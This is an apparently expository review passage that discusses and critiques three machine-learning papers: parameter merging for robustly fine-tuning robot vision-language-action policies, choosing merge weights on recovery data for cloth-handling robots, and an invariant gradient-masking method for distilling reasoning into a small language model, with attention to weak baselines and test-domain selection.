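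*Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (Yadav, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents RETAIN, which interpolates between a robot policy's weights from before and after fine-tuning, as WiSE-FT does. If the mixing proportion $\alpha$ is 0.5, the merged policy keeps half of the change from fine-tuning. Each part of the model can have its own $\alpha$, but merging only the language model was often enough. To add several skills, RETAIN fine-tunes the merged policy on the next task and merges again. Each merge scales down only the newest change, so further merges do not in themselves weaken earlier skills.

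Yadav and colleagues used about 50 demonstrations to teach a real robot arm to wipe a whiteboard and about 100 to teach it to put plates in a rack. They also used three simulated tasks, with about 45 demonstrations each. The shifted tests changed backgrounds, objects, starting positions and camera views. On the real robot, RETAIN's success rate under these shifts averaged about 40% higher than that of the best earlier fine-tuning methods. RETAIN worked better when the original policy had more pretraining data.

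RETAIN chose $\alpha$ by running the robot in one shifted scene and tested the policy in others, which resembles DomainBed's rule of holding out a source domain. It also tuned the learning rate and length of ordinary fine-tuning, which still overfitted. A fully equal comparison would let ordinary fine-tuning use the extra scene to choose these settings too. Success in that scene could also serve as a rough forecast for similar scenes, although picking the best of several values of $\alpha$ would make the forecast slightly too high.

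Merging may not be necessary to keep old skills. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that large pretrained policies sometimes forget nothing if training on a new task includes a small amount of old data. RETAIN's gains on changed versions of the new task are therefore more distinctive than its retention of old skills.

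### Choosing merging weights from recovery data

Yu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *χ0*, merged policies for robots that flatten, fold and hang clothes. They split the demonstrations for each task at random into four parts, fine-tuned a policy on each part, and combined the four:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\alpha_i\theta_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{4}\alpha_i=1$$

They chose the proportions $\alpha_i$ using recovery data, in which a person takes over from a failing robot and demonstrates how to correct the mistake. Deployed robots often encounter such situations, which are rare in the original demonstrations.

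They compared four ways of setting the proportions: equal proportions, gradient descent on the validation loss, a greedy search like that of model soups, and proportions based on the inverse of each policy's loss. Under the simplest version of the inverse rule, four policies with validation losses of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.20 would get proportions of 33%, 28%, 22% and 17%.

On the hanging task, every merged policy had a higher success rate than both the best of the four policies and a policy trained on all the data. Choosing the proportions on recovery data gave better and more consistent results than choosing them on held-out demonstrations from the training distribution. The text gives these rankings but not the success rates. Each rate comes from about 30 trials, which is enough to establish only large gains. If two policies both succeed about half the time, the standard error of the difference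 between their success rates is about 13 percentage points.

The paper's headline result, a success rate nearly 250% higher than that of the open-source policy π0.5, is for the whole system, which also includes extra recovery training, a measure of progress through each task, and smoother control of the arms. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, this gain implies that π0.5 succeeded in at most about 29% of trials.

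The baselines also do not show why merging worked. None was an average of four policies each trained on all the data, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of averaging from any benefit of splitting the demonstrations. If each of the four runs took the full 80,000 training steps, merging also used four times as much training as the single policy.

Validation loss on recovery data was a less consistent guide on the other two tasks. Yu, Sima and colleagues suggest that it is reliable only when the recovery data are close enough to what the robot encounters in use. They did not convert this loss into an expected success rate. They also found that the quality of the demonstrations could move success rates between 20% and 60% under otherwise identical settings, and call for measures that would predict data quality without a full training run.

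### Invariant Gradient Alignment

Distillation trains a small language model, the student, on the written reasoning of a larger one. The student may learn to associate a type of reasoning with the subject in which it appeared. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) compares gradients between subjects to try to prevent this. The method shares its initials with the older inter-environment gradient alignment, but it changes the update directly, as AND-mask does, instead of adding a penalty to the loss.

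They created the training domains with GPT-4.5, which extracted the logical structure of each of 50,000 problems and wrote four versions of it, one each about mathematics, medicine, law and science. After filtering, 39,000 sets of four remained. They used 80% of the sets for training and kept all four versions of a problem on the same side of the split.

For each weight $d$, the method computes the mean gradient $\bar g_d$ over the four domains and the variance $V_d$ between them. It then replaces the mean gradient with

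$$\bar g_d\,e^{-\tau V_d}$$

where $\tau=0.5$. If the four gradients are all 1, the variance is 0 and the update does not change. If they are 3, 1, 1 and −1, the mean is still 1, but the variance is 2 and the mask reduces the update to 0.37.

The student trains only low-rank adapters, which represent the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. Gradients can conflict in the large matrix without obviously conflicting in either thin one. The method therefore reconstructs the gradient for the large matrix, applies the mask there, and keeps the 16 largest components so that the result fits the adapters again.

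The mask depends on the scale of the gradients as well as on how much they disagree. If the gradients in the second example were ten times smaller, the variance would be 0.02 and the mask would be 0.99. Each large matrix in the student has about 16.8 million entries. If every domain's gradient for a matrix had length 1, the variances of all its entries would add up to at most 1, and almost every mask value would be very close to 1. The published algorithm doesn't rescale the gradients, so the mask could have a substantial effect on many entries only if the gradients were far longer than 1.

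### Results on shifted reasoning tasks

The student was LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023. Cheng and colleagues tested it on four benchmarks. ARB contains graduate-level problems, and training left out its law and biology sections. LogiQA 2.0 moved from business and academic texts to news and government reports, and MATH moved from algebra, number theory and combinatorics to probability, geometry and precalculus. ReClor used difficult questions from admissions tests. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the shifted versions:

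| Method | ARB | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning (ERM) | 65.1 | 61.2 | 70.3 | 58.4 |
| IRM | 69.1 | 64.3 | 72.7 | 60.8 |
| V-REx | 69.8 | 64.9 | 73.1 | 61.3 |
| SAND-mask, a refinement of AND-mask | 71.4 | 66.8 | 74.3 | 62.9 |
| Pareto gradient surgery | 73.2 | 69.3 | 76.5 | 65.8 |
| Four domains, no mask | 75.1 | 70.4 | 78.4 | – |
| Invariant Gradient Alignment | 79.4 | 74.8 | 82.1 | 71.6 |

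On ARB, the full method beats ERM by 14.3 points but beats the version without a mask by only 4.3. The unmasked version therefore beats ERM by ten points, even though both average the gradients of all four domains and Cheng and colleagues say that the ERM baseline used the full set of problems. The gap could come from the ERM baseline ignoring the grouping of problems into sets, or from the projection step, which the unmasked version may have kept, but they do not show that either has so large an effect.

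The unmasked version also beats every competing method on the three benchmarks where it has results. Taken at face value, IRM, V-REx and the other gradient methods did worse than simple averaging over the same domains. But all the methods used the same optimiser settings, and the paper describes no search over penalty strengths for IRM or V-REx, whose results depend heavily on them. The paper also justifies $\tau=0.5$ with accuracy on the shifted benchmarks, a form of test-domain selection. The 4.3-point gain is therefore a better estimate of the mask's effect than the 14.3-point one, and even that may be somewhat too high.

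The shifts may also be milder than they appear. The training sets included legal problems, and the shifted ARB score covered all five of its subjects, not just the two left out. In another test, ARB accuracy rose to 89.2% when different versions of the same problem could fall on both sides of the split. Cheng and colleagues rightly treat this as leakage, but so large an increase would be hard to explain if the benchmarks were completely separate from the original 50,000 problems.

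The paper also gives an upper bound on target loss, but never computes one of its terms, a distance between the training and test distributions. The final bound also omits a term that appears in the proof, the combined source and target loss of the best single model, which cannot be computed without target labels. Cheng and colleagues did not use the bound to forecast accuracy on any benchmark.

They measured invariance in the trained students by scoring how much a student's internal representations differ between versions of the same problem. The score fell from 0.142 for ERM to 0.031 for the full method, and ranking the methods by this score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy. However, the full method had the same score of 0.031 while its error rates were 20.6% on ARB, 25.2% on LogiQA 2.0, 17.9% on ReClor and 28.4% on MATH.
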